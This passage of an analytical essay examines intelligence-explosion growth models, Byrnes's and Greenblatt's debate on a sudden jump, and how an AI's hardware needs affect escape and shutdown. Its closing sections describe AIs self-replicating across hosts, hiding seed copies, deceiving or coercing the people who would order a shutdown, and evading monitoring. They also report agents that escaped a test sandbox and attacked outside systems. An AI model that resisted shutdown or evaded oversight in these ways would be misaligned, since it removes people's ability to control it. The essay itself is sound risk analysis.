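- At exactly 1, it is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1, which is harder to meet. With λ at 0.5 and γ at 0.5, β would have to be below 0.25, so the loop that exploded in the earlier example, at β = 0.3, would fizzle.
- Below 1, it is φ > 1. Each discovery would have to make the next one easier. A team of humans that never grew could then set off an explosion unaided, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

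If σ is below 1, Shulman and Sandberg were roughly right that an intelligence explosion could not outpace the supply of new hardware. Better software could still speed up research for a while, but lasting progress would require more machines for experiments.

A low σ would also make the desktop and supercomputer cases more alike. A desktop system that moved to a large cluster could run a million copies of itself, but most would be idle until the cluster finished their experiments. The supercomputer system needs most of the cluster just to think, so it would have to pause or slow its thinking to run a large test. If it gave half its time to testing, it could still run half as many experiments as the desktop system could on the same machine. Its disadvantage would be much larger if labour could replace experiments.

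### Two opposite estimates from four companies

AI companies' spending gives some evidence about σ. Computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, so a company that could easily replace people with computers would have shifted its spending towards computers. Whitfill and Wu collected figures from 2014 to 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

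They first compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other. Then they assumed that a laboratory needs experiments close to the size of its best models. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to a researcher, even though a unit of computation has become cheaper. This assumption gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

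Both results depend on how much compute each company used for research, which Whitfill and Wu mostly had to assume because companies rarely publish it. A news report said that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Their estimates of σ would not change if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it rose or fell over the decade.

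The assumption is a bigger problem for the estimate of −0.10. A laboratory's number of near-frontier experiments is its research compute divided by its training compute. The assumption fixes that ratio, so the number never changes and the data can't show how companies behave when they have more or fewer experiments. The same training figures also appear on both sides of the equation, so a close fit is partly automatic. Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate could be badly wrong.

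Later evidence shows that the ratio is very uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Different definitions of an experiment may explain some of the gap. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

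The estimate of 2.58 is based on somewhat better data, but accounting for the size of the training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the estimate's model were correct. Neither estimate is a good basis for a forecast.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The two estimates differ on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. If they don't, better software is enough to relieve the shortage. Forethought gives the example of algorithms so efficient that a laptop could train a system the size of GPT-3, which would let every researcher with a laptop run experiments of that size. But if researchers need to test ideas at the scale of the best models, and that scale grows with every gain in efficiency, the number of full-size tests a cluster can run never rises.

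OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 supports the first view, because the company predicted some of the model's properties from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. A laboratory that can extrapolate that far can run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one large one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed advantage like this speeds up research without changing whether an intelligence explosion occurs. To change that, the AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. It might, since a superintelligence could design its experiments more carefully, find errors before running them and stop each test as soon as the answer was clear.

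There is also evidence that small tests can mislead. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that better algorithms made training about 1.5 times more efficient each year at small scale but 2.5 times at frontier scale. A researcher who tested only on small models would have undervalued much of that progress. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and say an intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow along with frontier models.

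An AI could also pursue research that needs little testing, such as improving the instructions and tools given to a finished model. It might even design a system by reasoning from theory instead of training one. Nobody knows how much either approach could achieve, but a superintelligence short of computing power would have a strong incentive to try both.

### The feedback measured in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also look for signs that AI is already accelerating its own development. They ask whether progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed constant. The strength of this feedback loop is the product of three numbers: how much software improves in response to extra research effort, how much a more capable AI adds to that effort, and how much better software adds to the AI's capability. Acceleration sustains itself only if the product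 is above 1. If the three numbers were 2, 0.5 and 0.8, the product would be 0.8, and each round would produce less acceleration than the one before.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI capability into one score. By one estimate, AI self-improvement would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since the arrival of coding agents, the real figure has been about 9%, roughly three-fifths of what is needed. If the world stopped making AI chips in 2026, AI progress would probably slow down, even with help from current AIs.

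That conclusion might not hold for long. The 9% is a rough calculation from reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The companies don't publish how much computing they use to run AIs as researchers, which is one of the main figures outsiders would need in order to check this.

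Ord argues that whether growth eventually explodes depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course, so measurements from one period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule it out. The present figure also applies to AIs that help human researchers. A superintelligence would presumably be a far better researcher, and it could do the parts of the job that humans still do.

### How long each round takes

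The equations so far treat self-improvement as continuous, with each discovery instantly making the AI more productive. In practice, someone has to build the improved system first. Ord calls the time for one cycle of self-improvement the generation time.

If every generation takes the same time, growth can be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a finite date. That would require generations to shorten quickly enough for their total time to stay finite. In a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the generations instead took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time would grow without limit, and growth would not reach infinity at any finite date.

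Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher. A better method for the main phase of training takes months, and a new technology for printing chips takes decades. He expects the acceleration to end when the slow steps can't get any shorter. After that, progress might continue at a constant but very high rate until it neared some limit. That could still be dangerous, since AI that speeds up research only tenfold would bring a decade of progress every year.

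Scarce compute makes each round of self-improvement take longer if the new system has to be trained from scratch. The biggest training runs already take three months or more, and the same run takes twice as long on half as many chips. Forethought suggests that an AI could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, it could train a system with the equivalent of ten times the compute in a third of the time.

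In the supercomputer case, the cluster can't train a successor at full speed and run the existing system at the same time. The AI would have to shut down for most of the training run or let the run take much longer. People would have weeks or months to examine the old system and decide whether to start the new one. This delay would disappear if the AI could improve itself by small adjustments instead of retraining.

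A desktop system might avoid the delay too, but only if training it took little compute. A training run that takes a month on 1,000 chips would take under four hours on 200,000 if the work divided perfectly, and somewhat longer in practice. If training took months on one of the world's largest clusters, each new generation would take as long as in the supercomputer case, even though the finished system fits on a PC.

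### Room in the software and room in the hardware

Every version of the loop eventually stops. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of intelligence itself, how much intelligence a given amount of matter and energy can support, and the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. An intelligence explosion could also stop earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it, so Ord doubts that all explosions would end at the same level.

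Below those ceilings, the desktop system could grow mostly by adding hardware, while the supercomputer system could grow mostly by improving its software. Suppose, for illustration, that the best possible software could produce this level of intelligence with 10¹² FLOP/s, though nobody knows the real minimum. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 together perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s.

| | Needs at first (FLOP/s) | Possible gain from software | Possible gain from hardware | Both together |
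|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop case | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 200 million | 20 billion |
| Supercomputer case | 10²⁰ | 100 million | 200 | 20 billion |

The total gain is the same in both cases, since either system would finish with the best software on all the chips, but the time needed to get there could differ. The desktop system could make most of its gain by copying itself, which takes hours or days once it has access to the machines. The supercomputer system would have to make most of its gain through research. A hundred-million-fold improvement is about 27 doublings. At six months each, Forethought's estimate of the recent pace, they would take over 13 years. If the first took a month and each later one took 76% as long as the one before, they would take about four months. If each instead took 35% longer than the one before, as Forethought calculates for r = 0.7, they would take centuries.

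This makes the returns to research much more important in the supercomputer case. If self-improvement stalls early there, the AI will run on only one machine, or a few, for a long time, whereas an AI that runs on desktops would have millions of copies even if its self-improvement stalled.

The returns may also differ between the cases. Forethought notes that r must fall towards zero as software approaches the best possible, and infers that an explosion is more likely if AI researchers arrive early, while software can still improve a lot. The supercomputer system is further from that limit, so by this reasoning its r is more likely to be above 1.

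A comparison with the brain suggests that there could be a lot of room for AI to learn more efficiently. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, as Carlsmith thought likely, then 30 years of human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 200,000 H100s could do more than a thousand times as many in 100 days. If people can learn with so little computation, an AI that needed the cluster's whole output was probably wasting most of it.

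But an AI may not be able to recover the waste easily. Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress can come in a spurt and then stop when AI improves only one part of a system. If two necessary steps each use half of the computation, eliminating the computation in one of them only doubles overall efficiency. A program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Some of the supercomputer system's inefficiency may lie in parts that are just as hard for a superintelligence to improve.

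Ord's growth equation gives a rough estimate of which system would improve itself faster. On its PC, the desktop system has the same effective amount of labour as the supercomputer system, but its software is already a million times more efficient and the easy ideas are gone. With β at 0.3, its software would improve about 60 times more slowly. If it moved to the same cluster, it would have a million times more labour, and with λ at 0.5 and β still at 0.3, its software would improve about 16 times faster than the supercomputer system's. With β at 0.6, it would improve at a quarter of that system's speed, because the extra labour would not make up for the harder ideas. The desktop system would still have a million copies, so slower improvement would not make it the less powerful of the two.

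Each doubling also makes the supercomputer system a little more like the desktop one. After ten doublings, a system that once filled 200,000 chips would run on about 200, and the original cluster could hold a thousand copies of it.

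## The case for a sudden jump on cheap hardware

The growth models in the last section start when AIs can already do AI research. Steven Byrnes, who thinks one gaming PC could probably run a human-level mind, expects the important part to be over by then. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the fullest recent defence of something like the desktop case, he predicts that a small group will discover a new kind of learning algorithm. This algorithm would go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence within two years, without a large cluster.

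This is a minority view. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect today's language models to develop fairly smoothly into superintelligence.

### The cortex as an existence proof

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that no existing AI could come close to founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. People have done this, so some algorithm can. He thinks language models never will, whatever developers add to them, but that somebody will eventually find an algorithm that can.

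His evidence that a fairly simple one exists is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and simulations based on them do nothing useful. A correct theory would let programmers build something that could do whatever the cortex does.

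Byrnes also expects a single AI design of this kind to learn any job through practice, much as a person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours. Many researchers instead assume that people, or later AIs, will have to run a development project to fit AI to each new kind of work.

The cortex shows that a learning algorithm of this power is possible, but not that it differs much from existing algorithms. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter added that several quite different network designs now match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. If so, the cortex is evidence that the methods developers already use can work.

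### Training on ten chips

Byrnes thinks a gaming PC could train the AI, not only run it. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers were using in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He thinks a single gaming GPU might need many months, but a research group would more likely use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks.

The table checks this against two estimates of the computation in a human life. One assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 30 years, and the other is a commenter's rough figure. All times assume the chips run at full speed.

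| Training compute | One RTX 4090 | Ten H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of GPT-4's: 2 × 10²² FLOP | 7.6 years | 23 days |
| 30 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s: 10²³ FLOP | 38 years | 4 months |
| The commenter's lifetime figure: 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 115 years | 1 year |

On these figures, training on one gaming card is implausible unless the AI can learn with much less computation than a person does. Ten H100s look more realistic, although two weeks may be optimistic. The argument can still hold with this correction, because ten H100s are a negligible share of the world's supply. The commenter put the cost of the largest run in the table at about $200,000, and expected it to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

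### Thirty years of work at most

Byrnes expects that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research. A team of 15 would finish 30 person-years of research in two years. At the low end, one training run might produce the first impressive result and reach superintelligence in the same week.

He expects so little extra work because he thinks the hard part comes earlier. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which quickly gives them a lot of human ability but makes it unclear how they could go far beyond it. A person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to say the same thing in the same situation. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can even invent one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

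A brain-like AI would have to build its understanding from nothing, so it would struggle for a long time to do anything that language models couldn't already do better. But Byrnes thinks that whatever got it to human level should take it further with more training and little new research. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It was hard to create a program that could reach the level of a skilled human this way, but easy to make it much better than any human.

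Developers could also make several obvious improvements, such as giving the AI more neurons, running it faster, making it more curious, or combining what different copies had learned. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers whose details would make sense once somebody understood the basic algorithm.

The distance is short partly because Byrnes starts measuring when the new method becomes impressive, which requires it to do something valuable that language models can't. As language models improve, that threshold rises, and more of the new method's development happens before anyone outside the field notices. The people building it could still watch it improve for years.

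The resulting AI might need a day of reading and experimenting to learn about a subject such as cryptocurrency, but it would then understand it better than any human expert. Byrnes compares the AI to a million enhanced copies of John von Neumann thinking at very high speed. Running that many copies would take much more hardware than training. If each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ten H100s could run about 100 copies at human speed, and a million would take 100,000 H100s. A chip shortage would therefore do little to prevent the jump in intelligence, but it could greatly limit the number of copies.

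### A fast takeoff without self-improvement

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, also has the world changing radically within months, but for a different reason. In the scenario, AIs do the equivalent of millions of person-years of research to make the progress that Byrnes thinks will take at most 30 person-years. In terms of Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance is high and rises steeply, but optimization power grows even faster as the number of AI researchers increases. Byrnes expects low recalcitrance, so a few human researchers working at a normal pace would be enough.

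Hardware matters far more in *AI 2027* than in Byrnes's scenario, where having a tenth of the hardware would hardly affect the team of 15. To do a million person-years of research in one year, a company needs a million AI researchers at human speed, or 10,000 at a hundred times human speed. If it can run only a tenth as many, the same research takes ten years.

Byrnes expects the new AI to become good at AI research at some point, which would shorten the last part of an already short period. But he thinks Yudkowsky has put too much emphasis on this. An AI that could do excellent research would do it through a general competence that also worked in every other field, so it would already be dangerous. Whether it could then improve itself further, which the growth models are meant to settle, would matter less.

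### Superhuman before it has any users

Byrnes expects the new method to produce superintelligence before anyone releases a product based on it, and such a product might never appear. Customers would have no use for the early versions, which would be worse than language models. Training would be cheap, so the developers would not need revenue to buy chips. Instead of spending a month preparing the current version for release, an engineer could spend it making the next version much better. Byrnes also isn't sure that developers would use the AI much for their own work before it became superhuman.

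This would leave safety researchers with little to practise on, because early versions would lack the abilities that make a superintelligence dangerous and later ones would exist only briefly. Tests might also miss abilities that were about to appear, since an AI that keeps learning could fail a test and work out the answer a few days later. Byrnes doesn't expect these AIs to help much with alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that are safe for people. He thinks that by the time one could contribute, inventing a superintelligence would be easier for it than solving alignment.

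Keeping the algorithm secret would prevent most outside research, but publishing it would help rivals finish first. Byrnes concludes that, before the new method looks important, people need to work on alignment and on secure ways to test such systems. A group with a large lead and very good secrecy could slow down on purpose, but he expects that to add months, not years.

His pessimism about testing is more convincing at the short end of his range. If the transition took two years and each training run took two weeks, a team could train about 50 generations of prototypes. If the team chose to study the later ones, it might learn a lot about how the finished system would behave.

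Weaker AIs already in use might reduce the new AI's advantage, as they might in Shulman and Sandberg's scenario. Christiano has suggested that safe AIs could use up "free energy", his term for unexploited opportunities that a dangerous AI might use to gain power, such as chips that nobody has hacked or secured. Byrnes replies that a much more intelligent AI would find opportunities that the weaker ones had missed. Even if the transition came in five steps, he thinks at least one would be large enough to give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets it overpower everyone else. He doesn't say how small the steps would have to be to prevent this.

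### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes argues that a much more powerful method could exist without anyone having found it, even though many people could profit from it. He concedes that valuable technologies rarely arrive suddenly after years in which somebody could have invented them, but gives wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples that did. A simple idea can also be hard to find even when people want it badly. Nobody has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, though it would earn its discoverer $1 million.

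The suitcase is a weak comparison because few people were trying to improve suitcases. The mathematical example is better, but nobody has seen a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it can't show that the missing idea in AI is simple.

Another objection is that the cortex evolved in small steps, each of which had to be useful in itself. One commenter suggested that the brain's algorithm might therefore combine something like 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found half of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one no more capable than an unskilled worker, and would still have years of work ahead. Byrnes answered that half a brain-like algorithm would probably not do anything that language models couldn't. Another commenter pointed out that people may not find the pieces in the order that evolution did. A steam engine copied part by part may not move until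 the last part is in place, even though engineers developed the original through a series of cruder engines that all worked.

### Whether the first version would fill a cluster

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He accepts that a new method might replace language models, but expects its first useful version to be inefficient. It might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match the best human experts. Language-model companies would already own clusters large enough to try that. Greenblatt expects somebody to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research, and to do so more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

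He also disputes that AlphaZero is evidence for a sudden jump. Computers took many years to get from average to championship play in both chess and Go. By his rough estimate, ten times as much training compute moved AlphaZero up by two to four standard deviations among human Go players. Going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

How long a project would take to get 30 to 300 times more hardware depends on how much it starts with. A team using ten H100s could rent 300 to 3,000 of them and continue almost at once. A project that already used most of the world's AI chips would have to wait about three to five years for the supply to grow that much, at Epoch AI's rate of 3.3-fold a year. Greenblatt's numbers therefore allow a sudden jump if the first version needs as little hardware as Byrnes expects, and they imply a slow transition only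 if it needs nearly as much as Greenblatt thinks possible.

Greenblatt expects developers to smooth the transition further by combining the new method with language models, or by training it on large amounts of human text. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder the new method, arguing that a person with a brain module that made her repeat whatever someone else said would probably understand less. Greenblatt replied that developers need only find some way to benefit from human data, and that the reason brains don't use imitation more may be that people see so much less data than language models do.

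Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played quite well until a better approach overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this analogy instead suggests language models would automate a substantial share of human work, and then a new method would use enormous computing resources to pass the best humans over a year or two.

Greenblatt forecast that takeoff would last about six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100s would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. This scenario is an extreme version of Byrnes's prediction, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt thought a less extreme surprise was more likely, and gave a 10% chance that AI would jump ahead by at least two years'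 worth of progress before it could fully automate AI research.

### What the history of efficiency gains suggests

Byrnes's argument depends on a new method becoming efficient soon after it starts working. Greenblatt instead expects many small improvements over a long period, as most people believe has happened with language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that this belief about language models is also mostly wrong.

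Excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for matching data to model size, he estimates that better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. That is about 30% a year, far below Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold gain each year. He attributes most of the difference to the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales. Each time developers train a larger model, the measured gain over the old design grows, even if nobody has discovered anything new.

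As a check, Byrnes looks at a small model called nanochat, which matches GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat about $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that the saving might break down as follows:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from tuning the software to particular machines
- 8-fold from better training data

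A brain-like AI would rely much less on human data, so he expects it to have even less room for a long series of improvements. Its training runs would also be small enough for researchers to test ideas quickly.

Byrnes calls this weak evidence and says he has no experience training language models. His figures can also support Greenblatt's view. Learning algorithms and software tuning together produced a gain of about 12-fold, which took an entire industry seven years. If the first brain-like AI needed a thousand times too much computation to run on ten H100s, progress would have to be far faster than that to close the gap within two years. The estimate supports Byrnes's view only if the new method is already close to its maximum efficiency when it starts to work.

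At his lower rate of 30% a year, language models would take about 50 years to become a million times more efficient, compared with 12 or 13 years at Epoch AI's rate. If he is right, a superintelligence that ran on a desktop any time soon would almost certainly need a new method or a great deal of help from AI researchers.

### Language models in 2026

The argument could become irrelevant if language models reach superintelligence first. Byrnes claimed in 2025, without defending the claim, that they would never reach it, and he expected the answer to become clear quite soon.

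Since then, language models have produced new results on open problems in mathematics, including the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. Byrnes still holds his view. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check has made the models far more useful, but he thinks it mostly teaches them when to use abilities they already got from human text (*LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, 2026).

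In an example Byrnes invented, imitation raises a model's chance of solving a problem from almost zero to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. The chance doubles 322 times in the first step and about ten times in the second. Byrnes also cites experiments in which models without reinforcement learning could usually solve the same problems as models with it within a thousand attempts. He warns that these experiments used older, openly available models, and another paper reports problems that such models never solved.

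Language models' new mathematical results impress Byrnes less than AlphaZero did. In 72 hours, AlphaZero surpassed what human players had learned over centuries. Mathematicians who already know the field can understand the models' results fairly quickly, whereas a student may need many years to master a field that other people have built. Byrnes takes this to mean that the models are adding small steps to human knowledge. But most human mathematicians also make progress in small steps, and many small steps taken quickly could add up to a large advance.

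Knowing where a model's abilities came from isn't enough to tell how far they can go. Byrnes still thinks that people can work things out over long periods in a way that language models never will, but he finds it hard to say what this will prevent the models from doing. He is confident that language models couldn't wipe out humanity, develop technology centuries ahead of ours and settle the galaxy. They could do an enormous amount without contradicting that prediction.

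A new method might not take long to arrive either. In 2025, Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* places AI methods on a family tree, running from the neural networks of the 1950s through the transformer to the reasoning models of 2024, and discusses how new a paradigm AGI would need. A method that branched off recently might need only one or two discoveries. The cortex's algorithm, if it is as different as Byrnes believes, would have branched off earlier.

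Language models might also find the new method themselves. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. The tens of thousands of agents now working at Anthropic seem like more than that. Byrnes has said he may not care who discovers the method, because the greater danger comes afterwards. But who discovers it would affect how many copies could run at the start, since a small team might have ten H100s and a large company hundreds of thousands.

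## Escape and shutdown on common and on rare machines

In the scenarios so far, people decide which machines an AI runs on. An AI might also look for other machines itself, either to run more copies of itself or because it expects someone to switch it off. How far it could spread depends on how many other machines could run it.

### What a host needs

A host needs enough memory and speed to run the model. If several machines run one model together, they also need fast links to each other.

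A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each fills 1 terabyte. It needs at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, plus some memory for the text it is processing. A model with 50 billion parameters at 4 bits each fills 25 gigabytes. That is slightly too much for an RTX 4090, but the model fits on the card's 2025 successor, the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes.

Both hosts would be fast enough if human thought runs at around 10 tokens a second. The RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes a second from memory, so it could read all 25 gigabytes, and write a token, about 70 times a second. Thirteen H100s could write about 43 tokens a second with the larger model, before any communication delay. Memory capacity would therefore be a tighter limit than speed in both cases.

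Slow links would severely slow an AI that tried to run across many small machines. Forty-two gaming PCs with 24 gigabytes each could hold the trillion-parameter model, with a few of its layers on each. For every token, the PCs would have to work in turn, each passing its result to the next. If each step across the internet takes 20 milliseconds, a token takes over 0.8 seconds, so the model would think at about an eighth of human speed. It could keep the PCs busy by following many lines of thought at once, but each line would still be just as slow. A model that filled the memory of 200,000 H100s would need about 670,000 of these PCs, and a single token would take almost four hours to pass through them all.

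The internet connection also limits how quickly an AI can copy itself. At 100 megabits a second, copying 25 gigabytes takes about 33 minutes and copying a terabyte takes about 22 hours. A model that fills the memory of 200,000 H100s would take 15 days to copy even at 100 gigabits a second.

An AI could also store a copy of itself on hardware that can't run it. In the supercomputer case, the AI might need the cluster mainly for arithmetic, and its parameters might fit on a few ordinary disks. Cutting the cluster's power would then stop the AI without destroying it, and somebody could restart it years later on another large machine. Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, lists "seed AIs we can never exterminate" among the methods of takeover that Shulman described to him. Such a seed could start working at once if it runs on common hardware, but would have to wait for a supercomputer if it needs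 one.

### How many hosts exist

The 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 give a rough count of possible hosts.

| System | Smallest host | Hosts among the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion parameters at 4 bits | One H100 or one 32-gigabyte gaming card | 20 million, plus the gaming cards |
| 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 13 H100s | 1.5 million |
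| Supercomputer case | 200,000 H100s in one place | A few |

The count is approximate because an "H100-equivalent" compares chips by speed, not memory. Excluding chips that were not yet operating reduces the middle row to about a million. Gaming cards are harder to count, but 130,000 RTX 4090s alone had been sold by early 2023, and each could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits.

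Kimi K2.6 is a mid-sized model, so today's AI already has around a million possible hosts, which is much closer to the desktop case than to the supercomputer case. But most of those hosts are in a few companies' data centers, so an AI of this size would have far fewer owners to get past or hide from than one that could run on gaming PCs. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) add in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the sites able to run a model are smaller and less visible than those able to train it.

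### Reaching every copy

The authorities would know where to look for a superintelligence that needed a supercomputer, and once they had stopped the machine, no other copy could be running. If it could run on a desktop, they would have to find every copy.

Suppose that 100,000 PCs are each running a copy of an AI and that the authorities remove 99.9% of the copies in a day, leaving 100. If each copy can install another on a new PC every 33 minutes, there will be 100,000 again after ten doublings, or five and a half hours. Security updates and blocked connections would slow this down, possibly by a lot, but the authorities would still have to remove copies faster than new ones appeared.

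A small remnant of AIs could be dangerous without growing. Byrnes thinks that one or a few AIs as good at science as von Neumann could probably create and release a new pandemic. If he is right, cutting the number of AIs from 100,000 to 100 would greatly reduce what they could do, but it would not make people safe.

Shutting down an AI could also do enormous damage if it had spread through machines that people depend on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines AI systems taking over the internet to stop people from switching them off. According to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he thinks shutting down the internet might cost tens of trillions of dollars and kill thousands or even millions of people as supply chains collapsed. Switching off one cluster would instead deprive its owner of a machine that rents for around $10 billion a year. The difference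 would be smaller if much of the economy relied on that cluster.

Colgan and colleagues, who work mostly in political science, describe six steps that people could take against an AI out of its operator's control, from the mildest to the most drastic. The first two columns below summarize their analysis, and the third covers how the supercomputer case would change each step.

| Step | Why it might fail | If only one machine can host the AI |
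|---|---|---|
| Detect what the AI is doing | The AI hides it, or nobody is watching closely | No easier |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | It has accounts that nobody knows about | No easier |
| Have the developer shut down the model | Copies are running on other people's hardware | No other copy can run |
| Have the data centre's operator shut the building down | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Only one operator to persuade |
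| Force network companies to disconnect it | Many companies control the connections, and missing one is enough | Fewer connections to cut |
| Cut the electricity | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad | Backup power is still a problem |

Rare hardware helps most with the steps in the middle of the list. It does not help people notice that something is wrong, and every later step depends on their noticing.

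### Why one site might stay switched on

Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not legally cut the power to an AI fast enough, even if they knew which building it was in. If the companies involved refused to act, the officials' realistic option would be to go to court. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on their own backup power.

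In one illustrative scenario, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments from them. It doesn't need to run anywhere outside the data centre to do this. The developer of the original model has no control over the adapted one, and the company running it sees only false records.

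The scenario deliberately involves a moderately capable system, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. For a superintelligence, the law would probably matter less than whether anyone knew there was an emergency. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown. The AI could therefore cause several safeguards to fail together.

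The owners might also know about the danger and keep the machine on anyway, because stopping the only superintelligence would mean giving up a huge advantage. AI companies often justify going ahead by saying that someone else will if they don't. This excuse is weaker in the supercomputer case, where no rival has a machine that could run the same system, but the owner could still worry that a rival was building one.

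An AI does not have to leave its cluster to affect the world outside. It can send instructions over the network, hire people or give advice that its owners follow. Disconnecting the cluster from the internet would remove some of these channels, but people would still have to read the AI's answers to get any use from it. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), Ajeya Cotra describes AI agents that gradually come to run an AI company and the development of its later systems, while governments and armies grow dependent on them. By then, the people able to turn off the power might rely on the AI's advice about whether to do so.

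An AI confined to a rare machine could also design a smaller successor that runs on common ones. Software improvements might eventually shrink the superintelligence itself, but even a much less capable successor could be useful to it. Training a model of 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 200,000 H100s could do that in a little over four hours at full speed, or in about 17 days with 1% of its capacity. The AI would then face the same alignment problem as its human developers, since it would have to give the new model the goals it intended. It might decide that the risk was too great, but people could hardly rely on that.

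### The agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They affected OpenAI's own infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the actions against Hugging Face, according to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*. The agents also gained control of the cluster running their evaluation. Steckler mentions other incidents in which agents hacked companies or probed government websites.

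These agents probably used very little hardware. At the same ratio as Anthropic's 30,000 agents on about 10,000 Blackwell chips, 1,200 agents would need about 400 chips. A large, coordinated group of agents can therefore run on a tiny share of an AI company's machines, and someone monitoring only the company's total computing use might not notice anything unusual.

The Hugging Face incident also shows that agents can do harm elsewhere without leaving the machines they already run on, so rare hardware is a weaker safeguard than it appears when one considers only copying. Colgan and colleagues see signs that agents in tests could avoid monitoring and that they obtained accounts unknown to their operators. These failures occur at the first two steps in the table, where rare hardware doesn't help.

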